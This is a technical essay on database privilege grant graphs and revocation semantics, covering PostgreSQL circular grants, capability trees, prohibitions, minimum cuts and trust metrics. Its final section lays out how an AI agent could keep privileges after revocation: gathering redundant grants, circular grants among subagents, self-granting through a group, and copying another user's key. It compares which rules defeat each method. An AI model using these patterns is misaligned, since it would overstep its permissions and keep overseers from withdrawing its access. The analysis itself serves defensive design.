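`REVOKE SELECT ON employee FROM b GRANTED BY a CASCADE;`

The change belongs to PostgreSQL 19, whose release notes still had no release date on 9 October 2026.

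The clause helps superusers more than owners. An owner who doesn't inherit A's privileges can't name A as the grantor, so they need a superuser to break the circle. The superuser has to know that the circle exists, but PostgreSQL doesn't report it, and the remaining grants look like any others in the access list.

In January 2026, in the thread *Mystery with REVOKE PRIVILEGE*, Konstantin Knizhnik asked whether REVOKE without a named grantor should remove a privilege from a role no matter who had granted it. Lane did not think the command should mean that, even when the user running it had permission to revoke every grant. His answer fits the principle that each grantor is responsible for their own grants, but it means PostgreSQL has no single command that revokes every grant of a privilege to a user.

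### A full ban, a conditional ban or tracing

PostgreSQL's check is a conditional ban, which refuses a grant only if the grantor's authority depends on the grantee. A full ban would refuse every grant with the grant option that completes a cycle of such grants. Grants back to the owner can be exempt, because they support nobody who would otherwise lose support.

| Event | Full ban | PostgreSQL's conditional ban | Tracing at revocation |
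|---|---|---|---|
| D grants back to C, D's only source | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| B grants to A after A granted to B, and both also have O's grant | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| O then revokes its grants to A and B | both lose the privilege | both keep it | both lose it |

If the system keeps the local test, nothing weaker than a full ban is safe. Suppose the graph contains a circle of grants with the option that doesn't include the owner. The grantors outside the circle can revoke all their grants to its members, but none of these revocations cascades, because each member still has a grant from inside the circle. Once the last outside grant is gone, the members hold the privilege only through grants from one another. A full ban prevents such a circle from forming, and revocations can't create one because they only remove grants.

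A full ban refuses some useful grants. In the four-grant example, B's grant to A would give A an independent source, so A could keep the privilege if O withdrew its own grant. The ban refuses whichever comes second, A's grant to B or B's grant to A.

Other holders can also exploit a full ban. Suppose A has granted the privilege to C, and B has it from O. If C grants it to B, a path leads from A through C to B, so B can no longer give A the grant option, though B can still let A read the table. B did not ask for C's grant and can't revoke it. C can keep A from getting a second source, which amounts to the kind of veto over other people's grants that Rosenthal and Sciore warned against.

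The conditional ban avoids this, because B's own grant from O is enough to pass the check. When it works as intended, it refuses only grants that would give the grantee no independent source at that moment. But if D runs a single command that grants the privilege with the option to everyone on a team, including C, the error stops the whole command and nobody on the team receives anything. And if D later gets an independent source, D has to issue the grant to C again.

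That last requirement has the benefit of making D decide again whether to grant the privilege to C. With tracing, D's useless grant to C would stay on record as long as D had support, and it would start to matter once D got a source of its own, without any new decision by D. But this benefit is small compared with the harm the conditional ban does by letting A and B keep a privilege that the owner has taken from both.

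Tracing allows all of these grants and leaves no unsupported holder in place. The usual objection, that the search takes too much computation, is weak in PostgreSQL. The system stores all the grants on a table in a single list, and it already simulates a full cascade on a copy of that list whenever someone other than the owner makes a grant with the grant option. A search outward from the owner over the same list would replace the local test at revocation, and PostgreSQL could then drop its check for circular grants. The search would have to count only options that a role has directly, as the two patches of 2026 do, or role membership would cause the same errors.

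Tracing would also remove the obstacle to restoring legitimate grants. If the backup lists grants in the order a search from the owner reaches them, every grantor will hold the grant option before its own grants are restored. An orphaned grant from an older database would still fail to restore, because its grantor would lack the grant option.

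## When it matters which path a privilege came by

Tracing checks only whether some grant path leads from the owner to a holder. If two paths do, the system treats them as interchangeable, and the holder keeps access after losing either one. This is reasonable if every path carries the same authority, but it causes problems when a grantor gave the privilege for one purpose only, when grants carry conditions or time limits, or when someone on the path has forbidden a later holder to have the privilege.

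### Tying a grant to its source

In the management example of Griffiths and Wade, Alice revokes the privilege she granted Xenia, but Yusuf keeps the privilege Xenia granted him because Xenia also had it from Bob. The record doesn't show whether Xenia was passing on the privilege she got from Alice or the one she got from Bob.

With labelled grants, it does. Alice names her grant, and Xenia repeats the name in hers:

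`GRANT ALL RIGHTS ON employee TO xenia WITH GRANT OPTION AND LABEL L1;`

`GRANT ALL RIGHTS ON employee TO yusuf WITH LABEL L1;`

Bob's grant has no label, so when Alice revokes hers, the system also revokes every grant that Xenia made under the label L1. Xenia keeps all rights through Bob, but Yusuf loses his. Xenia's L1 grants would survive only if she also had an L1 grant from an independent source. Grants with the same label therefore behave like a separate grant graph. Circular grants can still arise in that graph, and Griffiths and Wade rely on timestamps there too.

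The label records which source Xenia meant to pass on, but it doesn't allow Alice to exclude Yusuf. Xenia also has the privilege from Bob without a label, so she can grant it to Yusuf again without one, and that grant survives Alice's revocation. Bob could also use the label L1 himself, since nothing in the proposal reserves a label for the grantor who introduced it. If grantors answer only for their own grants, neither act is an abuse, because Bob's authority doesn't come from Alice.

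#### The capability tree

Labelled grants were modelled on operating systems that automatically tie every grant to its source. Programs in these systems hold capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify an object and list what the holder may do with it. A program passes on a privilege by copying the token. Redell (1974) worked out how to revoke such copies in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*.

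In Redell's scheme, each copy becomes a child of the capability it came from, so all the capabilities for an object form a tree. No capability can contain a privilege that any of its ancestors lacks, so revoking a privilege from one capability also removes it from all its descendants. Redell arrived at this by requiring that revoking and copying give the same result in either order. If A revokes a privilege after C has copied the capability, C's copy must end up as it would have been had A revoked first. Griffiths and Wade's definition, which treats a revoked grant as if it had never happened, has a similar purpose.

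If each grant in the six-grant example produced a new copy, the tree would look like this:

| Time | New copy | Holder | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A₁ | A | O's original |
| 20 | B₁ | B | O's original |
| 30 | C₁ | C | A₁ |
| 40 | D₁ | D | C₁ |
| 50 | C₂ | C | D₁ |
| 60 | C₃ | C | B₁ |

When A revokes C₁, the system also deletes its descendants, D₁ and C₂. C still has the privilege through C₃, but D no longer has it. The system doesn't need to look for another source or compare times, because no copy has more than one parent. The copies can't form a cycle, because a copy is always newer than its parent. C₂, which D granted back to C at time 50, is a grandchild of C₁ and so can never support it.

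A person can still have several sources by holding several copies, as C does here. Redell wanted to allow this. In one of his examples, a program receives capabilities for the same object from two other programs, and each of them should be able to take back the capability it gave without affecting the other one. But C has to choose which copy to duplicate for D. At time 40 C had only C₁, so D's access depends on A alone until C also gives D a copy of C₃.

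Redell found a strict family tree too rigid for everyday use. Someone who moves a capability by copying it and discarding the original ends up with a child of the original, which has no power over its siblings. His design therefore lets the giver make either an equivalent copy, with the same place in the tree and the same power to revoke, or a child, which the giver can later revoke separately. The giver has to choose when handing over the capability, before finding out how far the recipient deserves trust. Redell advises making a revocable child whenever there is any doubt.

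### Conditions that add up along a path

Labels and capability trees separate paths that carry the same rights, whereas the accumulating conditions of Rosenthal and Sciore allow the rights to differ between paths. A grant's execute predicate limits use of the privilege, and its grant predicate limits passing it on. Both can refer to the time of day, the type of connection, the name of the grantee, the groups a user belongs to or the contents of the database.

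In one of their examples, the creator of a table lets Joe insert rows between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Joe may pass this privilege on only while he is a manager, and never to Mary. Joe then lets Amy insert rows on Mondays, but she can do so only between 8 and 6 because Joe cannot grant more than he has.

Let *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ be a chain of grants that starts at the owner and visits nobody twice. Let *p*ᵢ be the execute predicate of *e*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ its grant predicate. Then:

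- the chain is valid if *q*ᵢ(*e*ⱼ) is true whenever *i* < *j*;
- a valid chain justifies a new grant *f* by its last grantee if every *q*ᵢ(*f*) is true;
- a valid chain justifies a use *c* of the privilege by its last grantee if every *p*ᵢ(*c*) is true.

The system evaluates *q*ᵢ(*e*ⱼ) under the circumstances in which the grantor issued *e*ⱼ, so Amy's privilege remains valid if Joe later stops being a manager. Ordinary SQL is the special case in which execute predicates are always true, and a grant predicate is always true with the grant option and always false without it.

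Rosenthal and Sciore use an example with three users to show why the individual chains matter. The owner, x, grants the same privilege to y twice. The first grant lets y use the privilege only over a trusted connection but pass it on at any time. The second lets y use it over any connection but pass it on only at certain hours, which include 10 a.m. but not midnight. At midnight, y grants the privilege to z without adding conditions.

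| x's grant to y | Does it allow y's grant at midnight? | What z can do through this chain |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted connection only, pass on at any time | yes | use the privilege over a trusted connection |
| Any connection, pass on at certain hours | no | nothing, because the chain is invalid |

So z needs a trusted connection. If y had made the same grant at 10 a.m., both chains would be valid and z could use any connection.

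If the system kept only a summary of y's rights, it would correctly record that y can use the privilege over any connection and can pass it on at any time. It would then let z use the privilege over any connection, although no single chain from x allows that. The same mistake occurred earlier, when a system combined C's valid right to read, which came from B, with a grant option that C had only from D. When grants have conditions, the system can't keep a fixed list of holders. It has to find a chain that justifies each command, and the same user may rely on different chains at different times of day.

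This also means that the system has to store more information. The circumstances of a past grant don't change, so the system can evaluate most predicates once and store the result. But suppose x now makes a third grant to y, and y may pass the privilege on only while belonging to a group called Accountant. Y's midnight grant can follow this one in a chain only if y was in the group at the time, and the system may have no record of that. Rosenthal and Sciore suggest that each organisation decide in advance which circumstances to store. The system would treat everything else as unknown, and they rule out predicates that could allow a grant because a fact is missing. A chain may therefore fail just because nobody kept the evidence for it.

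### Grants with time limits

A time limit on a grant changes what revocation does to the grants further down. In *A Decentralized Temporal Authorization Model* (Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, 1996), every grant applies to a period, and someone who has the grant option for a period can make grants only for times within it. A grant is legal if, at every moment of its period, some chain of grants leads to it from the object's owner or one of its administrators. All the grants in that chain must be in force at that moment, and each must be older than the next, as under the timestamp rule. Different chains can cover different parts of the period, so a grant that loses one source may survive for part of its period.

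Bertino and colleagues illustrate this with four records. Ann and Ellen each let Bob read an object, Bob lets Chris read it, and Chris forbids David to read it. Ann then revokes Bob's privilege for times 60 to 200.

| Record | Made at | Period before | Period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann permits Bob | 5 | 50–200 | 50–59 |
| Ellen permits Bob | 50 | 80–150 | 80–150 |
| Bob permits Chris | 55 | 55–180 | 55–59 and 80–150 |
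| Chris forbids David | 60 | 60–70 | deleted |

Bob now has authority for times 50 to 59 from Ann and 80 to 150 from Ellen. The system keeps only the part of his grant to Chris that falls within these periods, so one record becomes two. Chris loses 50 of the original 126 time units. If Ellen had made her grant at time 58, after Bob's grant to Chris, her grant could not have supported his, and Chris would have kept only times 55 to 59.

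In the last row, Ann's revocation can give David access that he did not have before, which an administrator might not expect. In this model, someone with the grant option can issue prohibitions as well as permissions, and a prohibition overrides a permission where the two conflict. Chris's prohibition disappears because Chris no longer has authority for times 60 to 70. If David has a valid permission from someone else for those times, that permission now takes effect.

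The search remains easy with time limits if there are no prohibitions or derived permissions. To find out who has access at a given moment, the system searches only the grants in force then. The set of grants in force changes only when a grant's period starts or ends. With *n* grants there are at most 2*n* such changes, so 2*n* + 1 searches cover all times.

### Prohibitions that apply to some paths only

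A prohibition is harder to handle if its effect depends on who issued it. Under a rule called "predecessor takes precedence", A's prohibition on D overrides grants to D from people whose authority comes through A, but not grants from anyone else. Like strong revocation, the rule doesn't let A block B's grants to D when B's authority comes from elsewhere.

Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, examined what this rule costs. They add prohibitions to the grant graph as a second kind of arrow and call the result a delegation-revocation graph. Its nodes are principals, meaning users or processes, and for simplicity every grant carries the grant option. A good delegation chain is a sequence of principals *v*₀, …, *v*ₙ that meets these conditions:

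- *v*₀ is the owner;
- each *v*ᵢ has granted the privilege to *v*ᵢ₊₁;
- no *v*ᵢ has issued a prohibition against any *v*ⱼ with *i* ≤ *j*.

A principal has a safe access right if and only if a good delegation chain ends at that principal.

The definition closes a gap in two earlier ones, by Hagström and colleagues and by Aucher and colleagues. Take five grants among the users of the six-grant example: O→A, O→B, A→C, B→C and C→D. Suppose A and B both forbid D the privilege. Every chain to D passes through one of them, so D should have no access. But the earlier definitions considered each prohibition separately. C is independent of A because of the path through B, and of B because of the path through A, so neither prohibition blocked C's grant to D. Cramer and colleagues rightly treat this as a security threat. Under their definition, D has no good chain. If A alone had issued a prohibition,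 D would have a good chain through B.

Under the earlier definitions, the system can determine access in time quadratic in the number of principals. For the safe definition, Cramer and colleagues prove that determining whether a principal has safe access right is NP-complete in the number of principals in the delegation-revocation graph.

#### Why tracing no longer works

Tracing visits each user once and does not record the path it took to reach them. This is enough when there are no prohibitions, because C can pass on the same authority whichever path supports it. But suppose that only A has forbidden D. A search that reaches C through A finds C's grant to D blocked, and must visit C again, through B, to find the unblocked chain.

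With one fork, the system has to try two routes. But suppose C grants the privilege to two more users, who both grant it to the next person, and so on. Every fork adds four grants and doubles the number of routes. After 30 forks, the graph has 120 grants and 1,073,741,824 routes to the last holder. The system can't keep just one good route to each user, because a prohibition against someone further on may rule out that route but not another.

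The number of routes alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since a clever method might avoid trying them all. The proof uses a standard problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether one can choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "*a*₁ or *a*₂ or not *a*₃". Cramer and colleagues turn any such list into a delegation-revocation graph:

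1. For each variable, the graph has one principal for "true" and one for "false". Every chain from the owner must pass through one of the two, which fixes the variable's value.
2. For each clause, it has three principals, one for each alternative, and the chain must pass through one of them.
3. Each principal from step 1 forbids the privilege to every principal from step 2 that contradicts it.

A good chain reaches the end of the graph exactly when the chosen values satisfy every clause. In the paper's example, the clauses are "*a*₁ or *a*₂ or *a*₃" and "not *a*₁ or *a*₂ or not *a*₃", and the graph has 16 principals. A chain that makes *a*₂ true can use *a*₂ in both clauses. Since the graph grows only in proportion to the list of clauses, a fast way to determine access would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a given chain takes quadratic time.

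Rosenthal and Sciore's conditions have the same difficulty, although they set efficiency aside. If A makes all its grants on the condition that nobody may pass the privilege on to D, every longer chain through A to D becomes invalid, just as if A had issued a prohibition. Their grant predicates can therefore encode the graph from the proof, so finding a valid chain is at least as hard. Plain revocation is unaffected because it deletes grants and leaves a graph that can be searched by tracing.

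#### Restrictions that make the search manageable

Cramer and colleagues offer two restrictions under which the system can always determine access in polynomial time. The simpler one limits the length of chains. If no chain may be longer than *m*, the system can test every possible sequence of *n* principals in at most O(*n*^*m*) time. Both ends of the chain are fixed, so with 1,000 principals and at most four in a chain, the system has about a million combinations to test at worst. The limit has to apply to the whole system. Some earlier schemes let each owner choose a maximum, but an owner could then choose one too large to help.

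The other restriction is to arrange the principals in a tree, like a company in which everyone except the head has one direct superior. People may grant the privilege only to their direct subordinates, but they may forbid it to anyone below them, so that someone can act quickly when the direct superior is away. Only one path can then lead to each principal, which removes the hard choice between paths. The system checks that path in time quadratic in its length. Even Redell's tree is less strict, since it lets one person hold copies from several grantors.

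Cramer and colleagues also describe a practice that leaves the grants unrestricted. Any principal can issue a prohibition in an emergency, but must report the reasons to the owner. If the owner agrees, they issue the same prohibition and the original lapses. Otherwise, the original is withdrawn. The owner is on every chain, so the owner's prohibition applies to all of them. The system can remove the forbidden user from the graph and trace the rest as usual.

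The problem stays NP-complete while other people's prohibitions are in force, and an access request may then have to wait. Even so, this is the best of the three for most organisations, because it limits the hard case to short periods and lets everyone keep their second sources. It requires an owner who responds quickly.

### The price of predictable revocation

Labels and capability trees make it easier for a grantor to predict which grants a revocation will remove, but they don't show who will lose access. Unless Xenia has a second L1 source, Alice can be sure that Yusuf's L1 grant from Xenia will be removed, but she can't know whether he also has the privilege by another route. If Alice wants to keep Yusuf out, she needs a prohibition, and even then she can close only the routes that pass through her.

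This predictability comes with weaker protection against accidents for grantees. Suppose again that A is leaving a project and B takes over authorising C. With tracing, B's grant to C is enough for D to keep the privilege. In a capability tree, C must also copy B's token for D, and D must do the same for everyone further down. The timestamp rule requires less care than the tree, because B's grant supports whatever C grants afterwards, while in the tree C has to pick the right token every time.

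Passing on every token would restore the protection, but it would require a great many tokens. In a graph with ten forks of the kind described above, 40 grants give the last holder 1,024 paths. If everyone along the way passed on a copy of every token they received, the last holder would have 1,024 tokens, whereas a grant graph needs only the 40 grants.

Plain reachability is therefore the better default for people who need lasting access to a table. Tying a privilege to one source suits access that should end with a particular task. Griffiths and Wade mention a program that consumes the data another program produces. If the producer's owner granted access only to keep that pipeline running, the consumer does not need a second source of access once the pipeline stops.

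## How many revocations remove a privilege

A second source protects C from losing access by accident, but it also makes it harder for the owner to remove C's access on purpose. The minimum number of revocations needed to remove the privilege from C measures both effects. Unless stated otherwise, the counts below assume that the system uses tracing to decide whether a privilege survives.

### The minimum cut for a holder

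The minimum cut for a holder is the smallest set of grants, or of other holders, whose removal leaves no grant path from the owner to that holder. Grantors can remove grants by revoking them. An administrator can remove intermediate holders by disabling them, for example by closing their accounts, which removes every grant to and from them. A holder who received the privilege directly from the owner keeps it even if other people's accounts are closed. Repeated grants from one grantor to the same grantee count as one.

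Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, implies that the smallest number of grants that must be revoked to cut a holder off from the owner equals the largest number of grant paths from the owner to that holder such that no two share a grant. If the owner has made no direct grant to the holder, the smallest number of intermediate holders that must be disabled to cut the holder off equals the largest number of such paths such that no two share an intermediate holder.

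Half of the theorem is easy. If *k* paths share no grant, each of them needs its own revocation, so fewer than *k* revocations cannot be enough. The harder half is that *k* revocations always suffice when no larger set of such paths exists. The following procedure finds both the paths and the cut:

1. Find a grant path from the owner to the holder and mark its grants as used.
2. Search again from the owner, following unused grants forwards and used grants backwards. Going backwards along a used grant frees it, and the two paths exchange the rest of their routes.
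3. Repeat step 2 until the search no longer reaches the holder.
4. Take every grant that leads from a user the last search reached to a user it did not reach.

The grants from step 4 form a minimum cut. Each is already used by a path, because otherwise the search would have followed it. No path returns across the cut, since otherwise the search would have followed that path backwards. Each path therefore crosses the cut exactly once, so the cut contains as many grants as there are paths. Each search takes time linear in the number of grants, and the system needs at most one more search than the holder has direct grantors.

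For C in the six-grant example, the procedure finds the paths O→A→C and O→B→C. The last search gets no further than O, because both of O's grants are in use, so the cut consists of O→A and O→B. If the system runs the last search backwards from C, the cut consists of A→C and B→C. The minimum cut nearest the holder leaves at least as many people with the privilege as any other minimum cut.

| Holder | Fewest grants to revoke | Example | Fewest intermediate holders to disable |
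|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | O→A | impossible, since O granted directly |
| B | 1 | O→B | impossible, since O granted directly |
| C | 2 | A→C and B→C | 2 (A and B) |
| D | 1 | C→D | 1 (C) |

Only C can remove D's privilege with a single revocation, except under the timestamp rule, where A could also do so by revoking its grant to C.

Removing a privilege can take more revocations than account closures. Suppose O grants the privilege to three users who all grant it to M, and M grants it to three more users who all grant it to V. Removing V's privilege takes three revocations, but an administrator can also remove it by closing only M's account.

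Revoking every grant a holder has received always removes the privilege, so removal never takes more revocations than the holder has direct grantors. Limiting the number of grantors per holder therefore also limits the revocations needed. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a limit while working out what a system must remember about authority that AI agents delegate to one another. If each holder can have only one grantor, the system can keep a much smaller record, but no holder can have a second source for the privilege.

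Without a limit, a list of who has access is not enough to work out these numbers. Choi and colleagues consider a chain that runs from the owner through *N* holders. Users may add any of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 grants that skip ahead, none of which changes who can reach whom. With ten holders there are 45 such grants, so over 35 trillion different graphs have the same access list. For any two of these graphs, some series of revocations leaves a holder with the privilege in one but not the other.

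### Why a circle adds nothing

A holder *u* dominates another holder *v* if every grant path from the owner to *v* passes through *u*. To test this, the system removes *u* from the graph and checks whether the owner still reaches *v*. In the six-grant example, C dominates D, but neither A nor B dominates C.

Griffiths and Wade's informal test for revocation amounts to checking whether the revoker dominates the grantee, though they did not use the word. Domination also explains their remark that a grantor can have "lost control" of a privilege because of someone else's later grant. From time 30 until B's grant at time 60, A dominated C and could have removed C's privilege acting alone.

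Suppose that C dominates D. Then a grant from D to C does not change the number of revocations needed to remove C's privilege. The proof takes any set *S* of revocations that would remove C's privilege if D had never made its grant to C, and shows that *S* still works when D's grant is in the graph:

1. Suppose C keeps the privilege after the revocations in *S*. Some remaining grant path to C must then use D's grant.
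2. Take the part of this path before it first uses D's grant. It leads from the owner to D, so it passes through C.
3. Stop where this part first reaches C. The result is a grant path to C that contains neither D's grant nor any grant in *S*.
4. But *S* blocks every path to C that does without D's grant, which is a contradiction.

So removing C's privilege takes no more revocations than before, and it takes no fewer, because a new grant never removes a path. The proof works for a circle of any length, since it uses only the fact that C dominates the grantor. It also works when an administrator disables holders instead of revoking grants. If C created a hundred accounts, gave each the privilege and had each grant it back, removing C's privilege would still take two revocations, provided that none of the accounts had another source of the privilege.

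Domination matters here because a circular grant can still be useful. In the example where O grants the privilege to A and B, and they grant it to each other, A does not dominate B. B's grant raises the number of revocations A can withstand from zero to one, and A's grant does the same for B. But revoking both O→A and O→B still removes the privilege from A and B, as it would without their grants to each other.

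This holds for any group that doesn't include the owner. The whole group loses the privilege if revocations cut every path from the owner before it reaches a member, and no path uses a grant between members before that point. Grants between members can therefore let one member keep the privilege through grants that another received from outside the group, but they can't increase the number of revocations needed to remove it from all of them.

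A new grant from outside can increase the number of revocations needed to remove a privilege. If O grants the privilege to a new user E, and E grants it to C, then C has three separate paths and removing its privilege takes three revocations. Each new grant adds at most one revocation, because revoking that grant cancels its effect.

E's grant to C adds one to the number of revocations needed to remove C's privilege only if E would keep the privilege, with the grant option, after every pair of revocations that previously removed C's. Suppose E has the privilege from A instead of O. If A revokes its own grant to C, C keeps the privilege through the path O→A→E→C. But O can still remove C's privilege with two revocations, O→A and O→B. C has three grants from outside its circle that look independent, so counting its grantors would overestimate its protection.

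The proof does not apply to the local test. Under that test, once A and B have revoked their grants to C, C and D keep the privilege no matter how many further revocations other people make.

### Who can make the revocations

A minimum cut shows which revocations would be enough, but someone who wants the privilege removed may not be entitled to make them. Where grantors can revoke only their own grants, the owner in the six-grant example has to either persuade A and B to revoke A→C and B→C or revoke its own grants to A and B.

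A REVOKE command that fails removes no grant, and the failure may go unnoticed. A contributor to *Missing warning on revokes with grant options*, a thread on PostgreSQL's developers' mailing list, observed that PostgreSQL gives no warning when someone who holds the grant option tries to revoke a privilege that another user granted. An administrator should therefore check which grants remain rather than count the REVOKE commands people have run.

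The choice of revocations also determines who else loses access (the collateral loss). C has four minimum cuts, one for each way of choosing one grant from each of its two paths. The last row of the table adds a case in which O uses CASCADE to revoke only the grant options it gave to A and B.

| What the revokers do | Others who lose the privilege | Who can grant it to C again |
|---|---|---|
| A revokes A→C, B revokes B→C | D | O, A, B |
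| O revokes O→A, B revokes B→C | A, D | O, B |
| A revokes A→C, O revokes O→B | B, D | O, A |
| O revokes O→A and O→B | A, B, D | O |
| O revokes only the two grant options | D | O |

D loses the privilege in every row because C dominates D, unless someone who still has the grant option first grants the privilege to D directly. A and B keep their access if they cooperate, but if O has to act alone by revoking whole grants, A, B and D all lose access along with C.

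Revoking the grant options is the best of these for an owner who can't rely on A and B. Both can still read the table, and neither can restore C's privilege. But they can no longer share the table with anyone, and if each had granted the privilege to ten other people who had no other source, those twenty would lose it as well.

The smallest cut can do more harm than a larger one. In the variant where A grants the privilege to E and E grants it to C, two revocations are enough to remove C's privilege, but one of them must be O→A. Even if the other is B→C, which requires B's cooperation, A, D and E lose access along with C. Revoking A→C, B→C and E→C instead takes three revocations, but only D loses access along with C. When all the grantors cooperate, revoking every grant to C does the least damage, because it affects only C and the people C dominates.

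If some grantors refuse to cooperate, the owner can adapt the search by treating their grants as impossible to revoke. For example, if C refuses to revoke its grant to D, removing D's privilege takes two revocations instead of one, because the revokers then have to remove C's privilege. A solution always exists because every path starts with one of the owner's grants.

If each revocation has a weight, the search can look for the cut with the lowest total weight instead of the fewest revocations. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, do this for AI agents that have passed faulty results to one another, and estimate the weight of each intervention from the sound work it would stop. They prove that finding the combination with the lowest total weight is NP-hard in general when one revocation can remove several connections at once. A grant graph would present the same difficulty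 if a single command could revoke, say, all the grants that the members of a department had made. Closing individual accounts does not create this difficulty, because each closure affects only one node.

All these counts assume that nobody makes new grants in the meantime. A and B must both revoke their grants to remove C's privilege, but either of them can then restore it with one command. The cut that lets A and B keep their own privileges also leaves the most people able to undo it.

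A revoker who wants the privilege to stay removed needs a prohibition. If the owner issues it, the number of grant paths doesn't matter while the prohibition is in force.

### Where more paths are an advantage

Authentication researchers have used the same numbers for the opposite purpose. In *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems* (1997), Reiter and Stubblebine wanted to help people decide whether a public key, which others use to check a person's digital signature, really belongs to that person. In PGP, a system for signing and encrypting e-mail, users sign certificates vouching for one another's keys. A chain of certificates can lead from a key you trust to a stranger's key, but one careless or dishonest signer along the way makes the whole chain unreliable.

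Reiter and Stubblebine therefore looked for several chains and measured their independence in two ways. The first is the number of chains that share no intermediate key. The second is the smallest number of intermediate keys whose removal breaks every chain, ignoring any direct certificate. If *k* + 1 chains share no intermediate key and all give the same owner for a key, *k* compromised keys cannot have produced a false answer.

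By Menger's theorem, the two measures would always be equal if chains could have any length. But Reiter and Stubblebine let the user limit the length, because long chains involve many strangers, and the measures can then differ. Suppose a chain has three intermediate keys, each with a detour of two keys around it. If a chain may contain at most four intermediate keys, it can take only one detour. Removing any one key still leaves a chain, because each original key has a detour around it. Yet any two chains share at least one of the three original keys. The smallest cut therefore contains two keys, although no two chains are separate.

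Any fixed limit of four or more also makes finding the largest set of separate chains NP-hard, so Reiter and Stubblebine used approximate methods. Their web service, PathServer, answered more than 2,000 queries about PGP keys in about its first four months.

Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, asked how much protection any such method can give. Suppose *d* people have certified a key that most users accept. An attacker who takes over those people's keys can replace their certificates with certificates for a forgery. The new graph has the same shape as the old one, so a method that uses only the graph must accept the forgery wherever it accepted the genuine key. No such method can therefore withstand an attack on all *d* certifiers. Levien and Aiken designed a method that resists almost any attack on fewer than *d*, using the same flow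 calculation that finds minimum cuts.

Levien and Aiken also distinguish stealing a key from deceiving its owner. A thief can use the key to sign a certificate for the forgery. Someone who only persuades owners to trust a bad key has to deceive the people who certified the certifiers, and there are usually more of them. With ten certifiers per key and a moderate overlap among the people who certified them, Levien and Aiken calculate that a forgery takes ten stolen keys or fifty deceived owners. This protection requires many certificates, but in the PGP data they cite, about 35% of the keys in the main connected part of the graph had only one certifier.

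A large minimum cut helps a verifier, because an attacker has to compromise more intermediaries before a false claim succeeds. It makes revocation harder, because more people have to agree to revoke their grants before an unwanted privilege ends. A cautious verifier also requires several paths to agree, whereas one path is enough to hold a privilege in a grant graph.

A system can adjust that requirement. Suppose a holder has a maximum of *n* paths that share no intermediate holder, and the system requires *k* of them. A false claim then needs at least *k* compromised intermediaries, while an administrator has to disable *n* − *k* + 1 to remove the holder's privilege. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so increasing *k* makes false claims harder and revocation easier. C has two paths. Under the usual rule, where *k* is 1, either A or B can preserve C's privilege, but either could remove it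 if the system required both paths.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, allow for such requirements by recording the smallest sets of sources that together suffice. If A and B each suffice alone, both have to withdraw before C loses the privilege. If C needs both, one withdrawal is enough. The drawback of requiring both is that the second approver doesn't give C a spare source. An organisation that required two paths for everyone would also have to exempt people with direct grants from the owner, and D would lose access because D has no second grantor.

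*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses the verifier's version of the count for groups of AI agents that approve one another's actions. It defines an "authority cut" as the smallest group of compromised participants that can produce a valid approval for a false claim. Repeated signatures from one participant count once, just as repeated grants count once when one command revokes them all.

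Both uses of the number depend on the people behind the nodes acting separately. Reiter and Stubblebine acknowledge that a graph can't show that two key holders are close friends, and they leave it to the user to discount such paths. For a verifier, friendship always makes the count too optimistic, since one deception may fool both friends. For a revoker, friendship can help or hinder. If A and B follow each other's lead, persuading one may be enough to remove C's privilege, but if both are friends of C, both may refuse, and the owner then has to revoke the grants or grant options it gave them.

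## How an AI agent could make its authority hard to revoke

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose each action and carries it out with tools, such as a database connection or an e-mail account. It needs privileges to use those tools, and many agents can pass privileges on to subagents that they start to do part of the work. The rules for grant graphs are the same for agents as for people. But an agent can make grants much faster than a person, and as a side effect of other work, so fewer of its grants reflect a decision that anyone remembers making.

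In the six-grant example, suppose O is a company's data team, A and B are employees, C is an agent that works for both, and D is a subagent that C started.

### Patterns that outlast a revocation

The simplest way is to get the same privilege from several grantors, which requires no circular grants. C asks A for access to the table for one job, and later asks B for the same access for another. When A's job ends and A revokes the grant, C can still read the table through B, since the minimum cut for C is two. An agent that serves a whole department could collect twenty such grants, and no single grantor could then end its access.

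D may also grant the privilege back to C. This could happen innocently, for example if D returns an unfinished task together with all the access it requires. Of the revocation rules, only the local test lets C keep its access because of this grant.

C can stay outside the circle. Suppose C starts another subagent, E, and D and E grant the privilege to each other so that either can take over if the other fails. PostgreSQL's check accepts both grants, as in the earlier example with M, A and B. If an administrator then closes C's account, the local test leaves the grants between D and E in place, so both can keep working for C after it is gone.

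C could also use its membership of a group that holds the privilege with the grant option. It uses the group's option to grant the privilege to its own account, and keeps that grant after an administrator removes C from the group, much as in the database that Singla described. Whether the grant is later deleted depends on whom the system names as the grantor. If it names C, the grant has lost its support, and a search from the owner that treats membership as an arrow will delete it. If it names the group, C has a direct grant from a group that still holds the privilege, and none of the rules removes it.

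Finally, C may copy a credential, such as a password or an access key. A copy of C's own key can't be used to read the table once C loses the privilege. But if C has copied B's key, C can read the table as B for as long as B can. Copying the key adds no arrow to the graph, so there is no grant to revoke.

The following table shows the outcome for each pattern. The check at grant time is the one PostgreSQL uses. Disabling C means closing C's account. For the grant through a group, the system records C as the grantor.

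| Pattern and later events | Local test | Timestamp rule | Check at grant time | Tracing | Disabling C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both grant to C; A revokes | C keeps it | C keeps it | accepts both grants | C keeps it | C loses it |
| D grants back to C; A and B revoke | C and D keep it | C and D lose it | refuses D's grant | C and D lose it | C and D lose it |
| D and E grant to each other; A and B revoke C's grants | D and E keep it | D and E lose it | accepts both grants | D and E lose it | D and E keep it if the system uses the local test |
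| C grants to itself through a group, then leaves the group | C keeps it | C loses it, if the graph includes memberships | accepts the grant | C loses it, if the graph includes memberships | C loses it |
| C copies B's key; A and B revoke C's grants | C can act as B | C can act as B | has no grant to check | C can act as B | any running copy of C can act as B |

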